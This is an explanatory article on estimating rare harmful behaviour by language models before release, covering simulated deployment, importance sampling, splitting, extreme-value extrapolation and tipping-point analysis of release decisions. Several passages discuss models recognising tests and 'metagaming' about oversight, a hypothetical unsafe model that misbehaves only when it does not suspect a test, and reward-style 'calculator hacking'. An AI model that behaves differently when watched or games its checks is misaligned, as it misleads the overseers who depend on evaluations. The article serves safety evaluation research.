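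To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations inside the simulation. The mix of conversations then matched real use, but most of the large errors remained. The researchers trace these errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The mix of conversations, or operational profile, was therefore simulated more accurately than the environment, at least between models this similar and only months apart.

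### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The researchers compared their simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

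Three of the six failures of the challenging prompts were in the extremism category. The reported violation rate on those prompts was 0.0% for all four models, even though the models' rates in real use were, in order, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

The simulation estimated the size of GPT-5.4's rate more accurately than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. In the blinded analysis, it had been more accurate in eight of nine, but the researchers then found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. They therefore don't count the corrected result as confirming their hypothesis, although its *p*-value is 0.047.

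The simulation did not clearly beat simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, which takes far less work. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these larger changes are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about.

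Evaluators outside the company can't replay its private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. Its next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools, using copies of the original code and records of past tool responses. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5%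 of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

### How often models recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour from real use, simulated deployment and traditional evaluations, and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen or scored.

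| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model.

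A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose an unsafe model does harm once in 10,000 uses when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 traditional trials as tests, it could do harm in only the other 100. A clean result is then almost as likely from this model as from a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. In simulated deployment, the model would suspect a test about as often as it mistakenly does in real use, so its harm rate would be about the same in both.

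Searches of the model's reasoning can't detect suspicions the model doesn't write down. The classification covers such cases, but it measures what the model can tell when asked, not what it notices unprompted. The simulated records also came from GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations, so they don't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the previous replies.

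### The lowest rate the method can detect

The researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed the audit always finds a kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. With about 700,000 responses from real use, the threshold for 95% confidence was about 0.003% of responses, or 1 in 35,000. A kind that common would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one could therefore reach 5%.

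A harm just below this threshold would still occur up to 29 times a day at 1,000,000 uses a day. By the same calculation, simulating 200,000 responses before release would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000, equal to the unsafe rate in the running example.

There is little evidence that the audit catches the problems it should. The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Their audit would have caught this behavior before release, but the behavior was fairly common. The method also can't find harms that depend on an ability the previous model lacked, because no old conversation would call for that ability. For rarer harms, the researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to produce them and correcting for this afterwards, as in the example with 500 targeted tests.

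### Rare prompts and rare responses

A harm can be rare because few prompts can lead to it or because the prompts that can lead to it seldom do. Suppose one model always responds harmfully to a certain prompt, which makes up 1 in 10,000 uses, and another responds harmfully to any prompt 1 time in 10,000. If an evaluator samples one response to each of 10,000 representative prompts, both models have a 37% chance of passing.

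Researchers have developed ways to estimate a very small chance of harm for a given prompt. These would expose the second model with a single prompt, but they don't help with the first model unless the evaluator happens to include the dangerous prompt. A separate method extrapolates from many prompts to even more dangerous ones, using a different assumption.

### Importance sampling

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Rico Angell and his co-authors, shows that testing one response per request can miss harmful responses. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, the judge marked it as harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least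 one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The 74.0% is a share of requests, not a harm rate, and the judge's errors may account for some of it. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 responses. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses. If it made errors equally often on every request, its false-alarm rate on those responses can't have been much above 1 in 50,000.

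Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so the team used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered version of the model that does harm much more often, then corrected for the alteration. To make the altered version, they compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and pushed it in the unsafe direction as it wrote. The estimated probability of harm for a request is:

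(1/*k*) × sum over all *k* responses of [*h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

Here *x* is a response from the altered model, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge marks it harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that response with probability *p*(*x*), and the altered model with probability *q*(*x*).

Suppose the original model gives one harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a harm. The altered model gives the response about 250 times in 500 samples, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 0.0001. The original model would most likely never give the response in 500 samples. In the team's experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results.

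Without observed harmful responses from the original model, the method relies on the assumption that the altered model produces the same harmful responses more often. The altered model's probability of giving a response, *q*, must be above zero wherever the original model's probability, *p*, is. The team ensured this by blending the two models or by switching back to the original partway through a response.

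A harmful response with a probability above zero can still be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the original model also has a second harmful response that is as rare as the first, and the alteration doesn't make it more common. In 95% of runs of 500 samples, the second response doesn't appear, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 5%, it usually appears once, and the estimate is more than ten times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but an evaluator who runs the method once will probably get an estimate that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

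The team sampled 10,000 responses per request, so they could check their estimates against plain sampling only down to rates of roughly 1 in 10,000. Estimates of lower rates depend on the method being right. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

The probability of harm depended heavily on wording. The team had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. When one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was reworded to use "belittle", the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often harm will occur in deployment, where people ask for the same thing in many ways.

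### Splitting responses before they finish

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a splitting method that leaves the model unaltered and spends more computation on responses that seem to be heading for harm. The method starts many responses to one prompt, pauses them at intervals, and sorts the unfinished responses into groups. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

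Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The computer replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It cuts the other 98 down to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. If five of the 50 dangerous-looking copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

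Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the computer forms the groups, but bad groups make single runs unreliable. The method therefore makes up for the lack of observed harms by assuming that unfinished responses contain some sign of whether they will end in harm. If harm comes without warning, the computer copies the wrong responses and most runs give an estimate of zero, which an evaluator could mistake for evidence of safety.

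The choice of sign made a large difference in their experiments. A small story-writing model continued a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When the computer formed the early groups from the model's internal activity, the best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. When it used only the toxicity score of the text so far, the method was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because one can seldom tell from an early fragment how a story will end.

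The estimates are less precise than they appear. The best averages came within 1% to 4% of a reference value, but that value is uncertain because it came from about a million plain samples, which at this rate contain only about 13 toxic stories. The true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about half the reference value to 70% above it. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than their average value.

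Splitting showed its clearest advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm changed after sampling. For another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity score that counted as harmful and reused the old samples. The estimate from Angell's method was 58% too low, because the method had altered the model to produce the original, narrower kind of harm. Estimates from the versions of splitting that used internal activity stayed within about 2% of the reference value. Evaluators who expect to revise their scoring rules may therefore prefer splitting.

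The method also gave reasonable estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, but the reported harm probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. A few thousand plain samples are enough to measure such rates, so these results don't show how well splitting works on a modern model when harm is much rarer.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

The most dangerous prompts may be too rare to appear in the tests. To address this, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of harm for each of perhaps 1,000 queries, then use the highest estimates to predict how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries would be.

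The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a query with probability *p* of producing harm, they calculate a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Under fairly general conditions, the theory says that the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the one called the Gumbel distribution. In this pattern, if *S*(*ψ*) is the fraction of queries that score above *ψ*, then ln *S*(*ψ*) is close to a straight line for high scores:

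ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, because the worst of *n* queries should fall at about that point, and convert the score there back into a probability.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing harm, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, and if the straight-line trend holds, it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce harm about 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 10% of the time. An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no harm.

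They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

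These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful answer for each substance, which a computer can calculate without sampling, so they didn't count other wordings of the same instructions. Importance sampling could give better values for each query. Angell and his co-authors used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen paraphrases, and the prediction closely matched the result. However, they had split a single set of paraphrases at random, so the unseen ones were of the same kinds as those they had measured.

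This method doesn't observe the dangerous queries. It assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and that the line fitted to the top ten scores stays straight far beyond them. The forecast can fail even if the first assumption is true. In the earlier example, 1 in 10,000 uses was of the dangerous kind, and 1% of those led to harm. A representative sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. The ten highest scores would then all come from other kinds of conversation, where the model never does harm, and extending the line would not predict the one harm a day in that example.

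## How far can the assumptions move before the verdict changes?

An evaluator can seldom determine the exact values of an unsafe model's harm rate, the dependence between trials or the prior. But a release decision depends only on which side of a threshold the evidence falls, and that may be the same for every value that anyone would seriously defend.

### The decision rule

Releasing an unsafe model does damage, and holding back an acceptable one delays its benefits for nothing. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let *u* be the probability, after the tests, that the model is unsafe. Counted in needless delays, releasing costs *uL* on average and holding back costs 1 − *u*. Releasing is the cheaper choice if *u*/(1 − *u*) is at most 1/*L*. By Bayes' theorem, *u*/(1 − *u*) equals the prior odds that the model is unsafe divided by the likelihood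 ratio, so the developer should release when:

likelihood ratio ≥ prior odds of being unsafe × *L*

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe deployment would be 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator needs a likelihood ratio of at least 100 to approve deployment. Kaur usually assumes that an acceptable model does harm half as often as an unsafe one. Reaching 100 then takes 915 clean tests at an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. In the running example the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the unsafe one, so about 46,500 clean tests would be enough. The 10,000 trials actually run give a likelihood ratio of 2.69, so from even odds they justify a release only if a wrong release is at most 2.69 times as bad as a needless delay.

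The rule compares only two options. A developer can also run more tests or release the model to fewer people, and either of these may be better than the two it compares.

### Sixteen verdicts on one clean result

Some developers may prefer to set a maximum for *u* directly. Suppose the limit is 1%, which is equivalent to setting *L* to 99. The evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe, and the model then passes 10,000 tests. An acceptable model causes harm once in 1,000,000 uses, as before.

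The table varies four assumptions. Each takes a favourable or an unfavourable value, except that the prior starts at the less favourable 10%. The tests may count as 10,000 independent trials, or as only 1,000 because the prompts are repetitive. There may also be a 10% chance that an unsafe model has a blind spot that lets it pass every test. The last two columns give the probability that the model is unsafe after it passes every test.

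| Unsafe harm rate | Trials the tests count as | Chance of a shared blind spot | Prior of 10% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.9% | 0.37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 4.6% | 0.43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 4.0% | 0.37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 4.6% | 0.44% |
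| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 9.1% | 0.91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 9.2% | 0.92% |

With a prior of 10%, the model easily meets the 1% limit in the top row and misses it in the other seven. Any one of the three unfavourable values is enough to change the verdict.

The shared blind spot leaves the probability that a model is unsafe at 1.1%, the closest miss to the 1% target, but it is the hardest problem to fix. Lowering that probability from 10% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, and a 10% chance of a shared blind spot caps the ratio at 10, no matter how many tests with that blind spot are added. If the only problem is that unsafe models do harm once in 10,000 uses, about 24,200 clean trials would be enough.

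With a prior of 1%, the model meets the limit in every row, mainly because the prior already equals the limit. Any result that favoured safety, however slightly, would have been enough. In the bottom row, 10,000 clean tests lower the probability only from 1% to 0.92%.

### Finding the value that flips the verdict

The table shows that the verdict changes between an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000. Meeting the standard takes a likelihood ratio of at least 11, so an unsafe model must be at most one-eleventh as likely to pass as an acceptable one. An acceptable model passes with probability 0.990, so an unsafe one may pass with probability 0.090 at most. Setting (1 − *p*)^10,000 equal to 0.090 gives a harm rate of 1 in 4,150. The clean result justifies a release only if unsafe models do harm at least that often.

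We can apply the same method to the other assumptions, changing one at a time. The right-hand column starts from a model that fails the standard, so it lists the values that would change the verdict to release.

| Assumption | Starting value | Flips at, if the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000 | Flips at, if the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of being unsafe | 10% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
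| Trials the tests count as | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24,200 |
| Chance of a shared blind spot | 0 | 9.0% | no value is low enough |
| Cost of a wrong release, in needless delays | 99 | 197,000 | 24 |

If unsafe models do harm once in 1,000 uses, people who disagree widely about the prior or the costs can still agree to release, and should spend their time on the blind spot. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the decision depends heavily on the prior, and anyone who wants to release the model on this evidence has to defend a prior below 2.6%.

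Some of these values must be converted into other terms before anyone can judge them. Few people have a view on whether 10,000 tests are equivalent to 2,400 independent ones. If the prompts come in families of ten, that reduction corresponds to a correlation within families of about 0.35 by the design-effect shortcut, or about 0.6 under the beta-binomial model. An evaluator who thinks the correlation is around 0.1 doesn't need to worry about it in this case.

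The idea of solving for the prior goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) retells what may be its first published use, in 1950. A person who claims extra-sensory perception guesses random digits from 0 to 9, and each correct guess multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by ten. Three in a row still leave the claim improbable for anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000, while 20 in a row would persuade anyone whose prior odds were above 1 in 10²⁰. Believers and sceptics can each see which priors they would have to justify, without having to agree on one.

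Some statisticians object that reversing Bayes' theorem invites cheating, since people can pick the prior that gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues report the reply that the method doesn't make such cheating unavoidable. In a safety evaluation it may even make cheating harder, because a developer who publishes "this release requires a prior below 2.6%" shows critics exactly which assumption to challenge.

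When no formula gives the answer, researchers can search for it by computer. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) describes a procedure in which they try a list of values for one setting of the prior, in an order fixed beforehand, and record the first value that changes the conclusion.

In some statistical problems, changing the prior can reverse the direction of the evidence as well as change its strength. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) gives an example in which the data favour a real effect if the prior's standard deviation is below 0.99, but favour no effect by a factor of 1.47 if it is 1.5. As long as unsafe models do harm in the tests more often than acceptable ones, changing the assumptions can weaken the evidence from a clean result, bringing the likelihood ratio close to 1, but can't reverse it.

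### Several small changes at once

Changing one assumption at a time can make a verdict look sturdier than it is. For the favourable top row, with a prior of 10%, the probability that the model is unsafe after the clean result becomes 0.2% if unsafe models do harm once in 2,500 uses, 0.08% if the tests count as 5,000 trials, and 0.6% if there is a 5% chance of a shared blind spot. Each of these moderate changes alone leaves the model within the 1% limit, but all three together raise the probability to 2.0%.

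An evaluator should therefore also try combinations of assumptions, as in the table of sixteen verdicts. There, all eight combinations of the three assumptions other than the prior lead to release if the prior is below about 1.1%, and none does if it is above 99.6%. For any prior in between, the verdict depends on those three assumptions.

The definition of harm is another assumption that changes the harm rate. When Broadwater counted only harmful responses, Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11.4 when he added failures to refuse, and fell to 2.5 when he added gibberish as well. Gemma was worse under all three definitions, so the verdict didn't change, but the size of the gap did.

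### From remaining doubt to harms a day

A probability of being unsafe doesn't show how much harm to expect. That also depends on how the model will be used:

expected harms a day = uses a day × [P(unsafe) × unsafe rate + P(acceptable) × acceptable rate]

The next table applies this to the first four cases the evaluator would examine from a prior of 10%.

| Assumptions | Probability of being unsafe | 10,000 uses a day | 1,000,000 uses a day | 100,000,000 uses a day |
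|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000 | 4.0% | 0.05 | 4.9 | 490 |
| Unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, 10% chance of a blind spot | 1.1% | 0.12 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, tests count as 1,000 trials | 3.9% | 0.40 | 40 | 4,000 |

Suppose the developer will tolerate ten expected harms a day. At 10,000 uses a day, the release is sound in all four cases. At a million uses, it is sound only in the first two, and at 100 million, it is sound in none. Even a model that is certainly acceptable causes 100 harms a day at 100 million uses, so a developer who expects that much use has to set a lower acceptable rate and redo the analysis.

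The second and third cases rank differently depending on whether the standard is the probability of being unsafe or the expected number of harms. The model with a possible blind spot is less likely to be unsafe, at 1.1% against 4.0%, but its expected harms are more than twice as high because, if unsafe, it does harm ten times as often. A limit on the probability of being unsafe therefore can't replace a limit on harm.

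These are averages over two very different outcomes. In the second case, at a million uses a day, there is a 96% chance that the model causes about one harm a day and a 4% chance that it causes about 100, so the average of 4.9 does not describe a typical day.

Higher use can also change the verdict by raising the cost ratio, *L*. Suppose the damage from a wrong release grows in proportion to use, the cost of a delay stays fixed, and *L* is 10 at a million uses a day. In the second case, the odds that the model is acceptable are 24 to 1 after the tests, so the developer should release it at that volume but wait at ten million uses a day, where *L* is 100. The verdict changes at 2.4 million uses a day, where *L* reaches 24. But if a delay also costs more when more people are waiting for the model, *L* may hardly change, and higher use then matters only if there is an absolute limit on harm.

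The expected harm depends on who can use the model as well as how often it is used. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each success. They multiply the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower when access is restricted, and possibly higher when the developer publishes the model's weights. For a model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they calculate that the added harm stays below $1 billion a year only if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. That implies roughly $67 billion a year with public access.

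Anterola and colleagues chose their own values for most of the inputs and call them illustrative. They also anchored the calculation to an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime without AI, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access exceeds the $1 billion limit across that whole range. But the exposure that would meet the limit falls from about 7.5% at the low end of the range to 0.75% at the high end, and they accept that the verdict on restricted access depends on the calibration. Knowing that only the verdict on public access holds across the range is more useful than knowing the figure of $67 billion.

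### What an evaluator has to publish

Nobody outside the company can repeat this analysis from a statement that 10,000 tests found no harm. Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields, which the evaluator completes for each model and each category of harm. For the calculations here, the most important entries are:

- the harm category, the threat it represents, and how the evaluator tried to draw it out
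- the unit counted as a trial, the exact numbers of trials and harms in that unit, and the number of responses per prompt
- the correlation within groups of prompts, or an upper bound on it, with the effective sample size
- how often the procedure succeeds against a known unsafe model, and an estimate or bound for acceptable models
- the likelihood ratio, the threshold it had to reach, and the prior odds and cost ratio that set the threshold

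Other fields cover confidence bounds, statistical power, how much the prompts differ from each part of real use, and whether safety carries over to reworded requests and new kinds of attack. In another, the evaluator states the strongest claim the design supports. If the harm is probably too rare for clean results to be informative, the evaluator says so there instead and lists the other evidence the developer relies on.

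The template has no field for the chance of a shared blind spot or for the expected volume of use. Either can change the verdict, so an evaluator should add both. Kaur also wants evaluators to register their decision criteria before the tests. Otherwise a developer could calculate the tipping values first and then choose a cost ratio or a prior that gives the verdict it wants.

Laboratories already have most of this information but seem to publish it rarely. Her preliminary review covered nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including the GPT-4 technical report, the Claude 4 system card and the Llama 3 paper. They gave exact counts for only one result. Without exact counts and some measure of dependence, a reader can't work out the likelihood ratio, let alone how far it might move. The documents date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may be better.

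### Confidence in two safety cases

Safety cases face a similar problem because they combine many uncertain claims into one conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this numerically for part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. That part claims that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three further claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the system goes offline within one day after that.

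For illustration, they gave the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and added four more for the steps that link the evidence to the claims and the claims to the conclusion. Multiplying all seven, which assumes independence, gave a confidence of 20%. A second method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, gave zero because the doubts came to more than 1.

The two methods give 20% and zero because they treat dependence differently. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both, but the second method doesn't need it. However the claims are related, the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing. The second method therefore gives the lowest confidence compatible with the seven numbers.

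They also calculated that, by either method, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that anyone could achieve this for claims about future events, and the seven components were a small fragment of a full safety case. The requirement would be less severe if the claims tended to fail together, as they might when one team and one budget support them all. Shared causes of failure make a set of passed tests weaker evidence, but they help here because every claim has to hold. If all seven doubts had exactly the same cause, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

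In both methods, each added claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case scores worse. The framework they used, Assurance 2.0, lets assessors correct for this by hand, which brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. Over ten runs, the estimated probability that a given objection to the safety case was valid had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a panel with a shared bias would be just as consistent.

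*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who argues that the expected yearly harm from misuse is below a threshold *T*. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then uses a model of misuse to estimate how much that extra time lowers novices' chance of success, and how many give up. Expected harm is the number of attempts a year, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success. The developer subtracts the harm that would occur without the AI assistant and compares the difference with *T*.

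Experts have to estimate several of these inputs by judgement, including the number of attempts and the damage. The tipping values for those two are easy to find because the result is proportional to each. If the estimate is half of *T*, the verdict holds until one of them doubles. Clymer and colleagues also calculated something close to a tipping value for the developer's reaction time. In a simulation with example settings, a method that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk above *T*. The developer in their example promises to respond within one month, which leaves a two-month margin.

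Other published examples only compare a single estimate with a limit. In one from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a system has an estimated risk score of 0.18 and the organisation's limit is 0.25, so the system counts as acceptable. The verdict would change if the true score were 39% higher than the estimate. The example gives no range for the score, so a reader can't tell how likely an error of that size is.

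### Do invented numbers make things worse?

A critic could say that this analysis presents guesses as measurements. Nobody has measured the chance of a shared blind spot, and multiplying a guessed 10% by a guessed prior gives a figure like 1.1%, whose decimal place is meaningless. A manager who compares that figure with a 1% limit may still take the difference seriously. Clymer and colleagues share some of this concern. They call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and urge caution whenever a safety case is very sensitive to its details, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

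The criticism of the 1.1% is right, but it has less force against a tipping value. To use the 9.0% tipping value for the blind spot, an evaluator only needs to know whether the chance of a blind spot could plausibly be above 9%. If the evaluator's range is 2% to 30%, the tests don't settle whether to release the model. That result is useful because it gives the developer a reason to look for evidence about blind spots before running another 10,000 tests. A developer who releases the model because it passed still assumes that a blind spot is unlikely enough, even without putting a number on it.

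This defence has limits, because people can invent a range as easily as a number, and a narrow range makes a fragile verdict look robust. Nobody calculates a tipping value for an assumption they didn't think to vary. In the table of sixteen verdicts, an evaluator who had never considered blind spots would have reported a 0.0005% chance that the model was unsafe, and could have varied the prior up to 99% without discovering the problem.

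When the plausible range includes the value at which the verdict changes, a developer can sometimes choose a rule that doesn't need the disputed number. Anterola and colleagues' lowest trigger for stronger safeguards applies once a model completes an entire simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They justify this trigger by noting that no model had done so before 2026, not by their estimate of the damage in dollars. The result still depends on how much computation the evaluator allows, because a model that fails all ten attempts under one limit may succeed under a higher one. They therefore fix the limit in advance.
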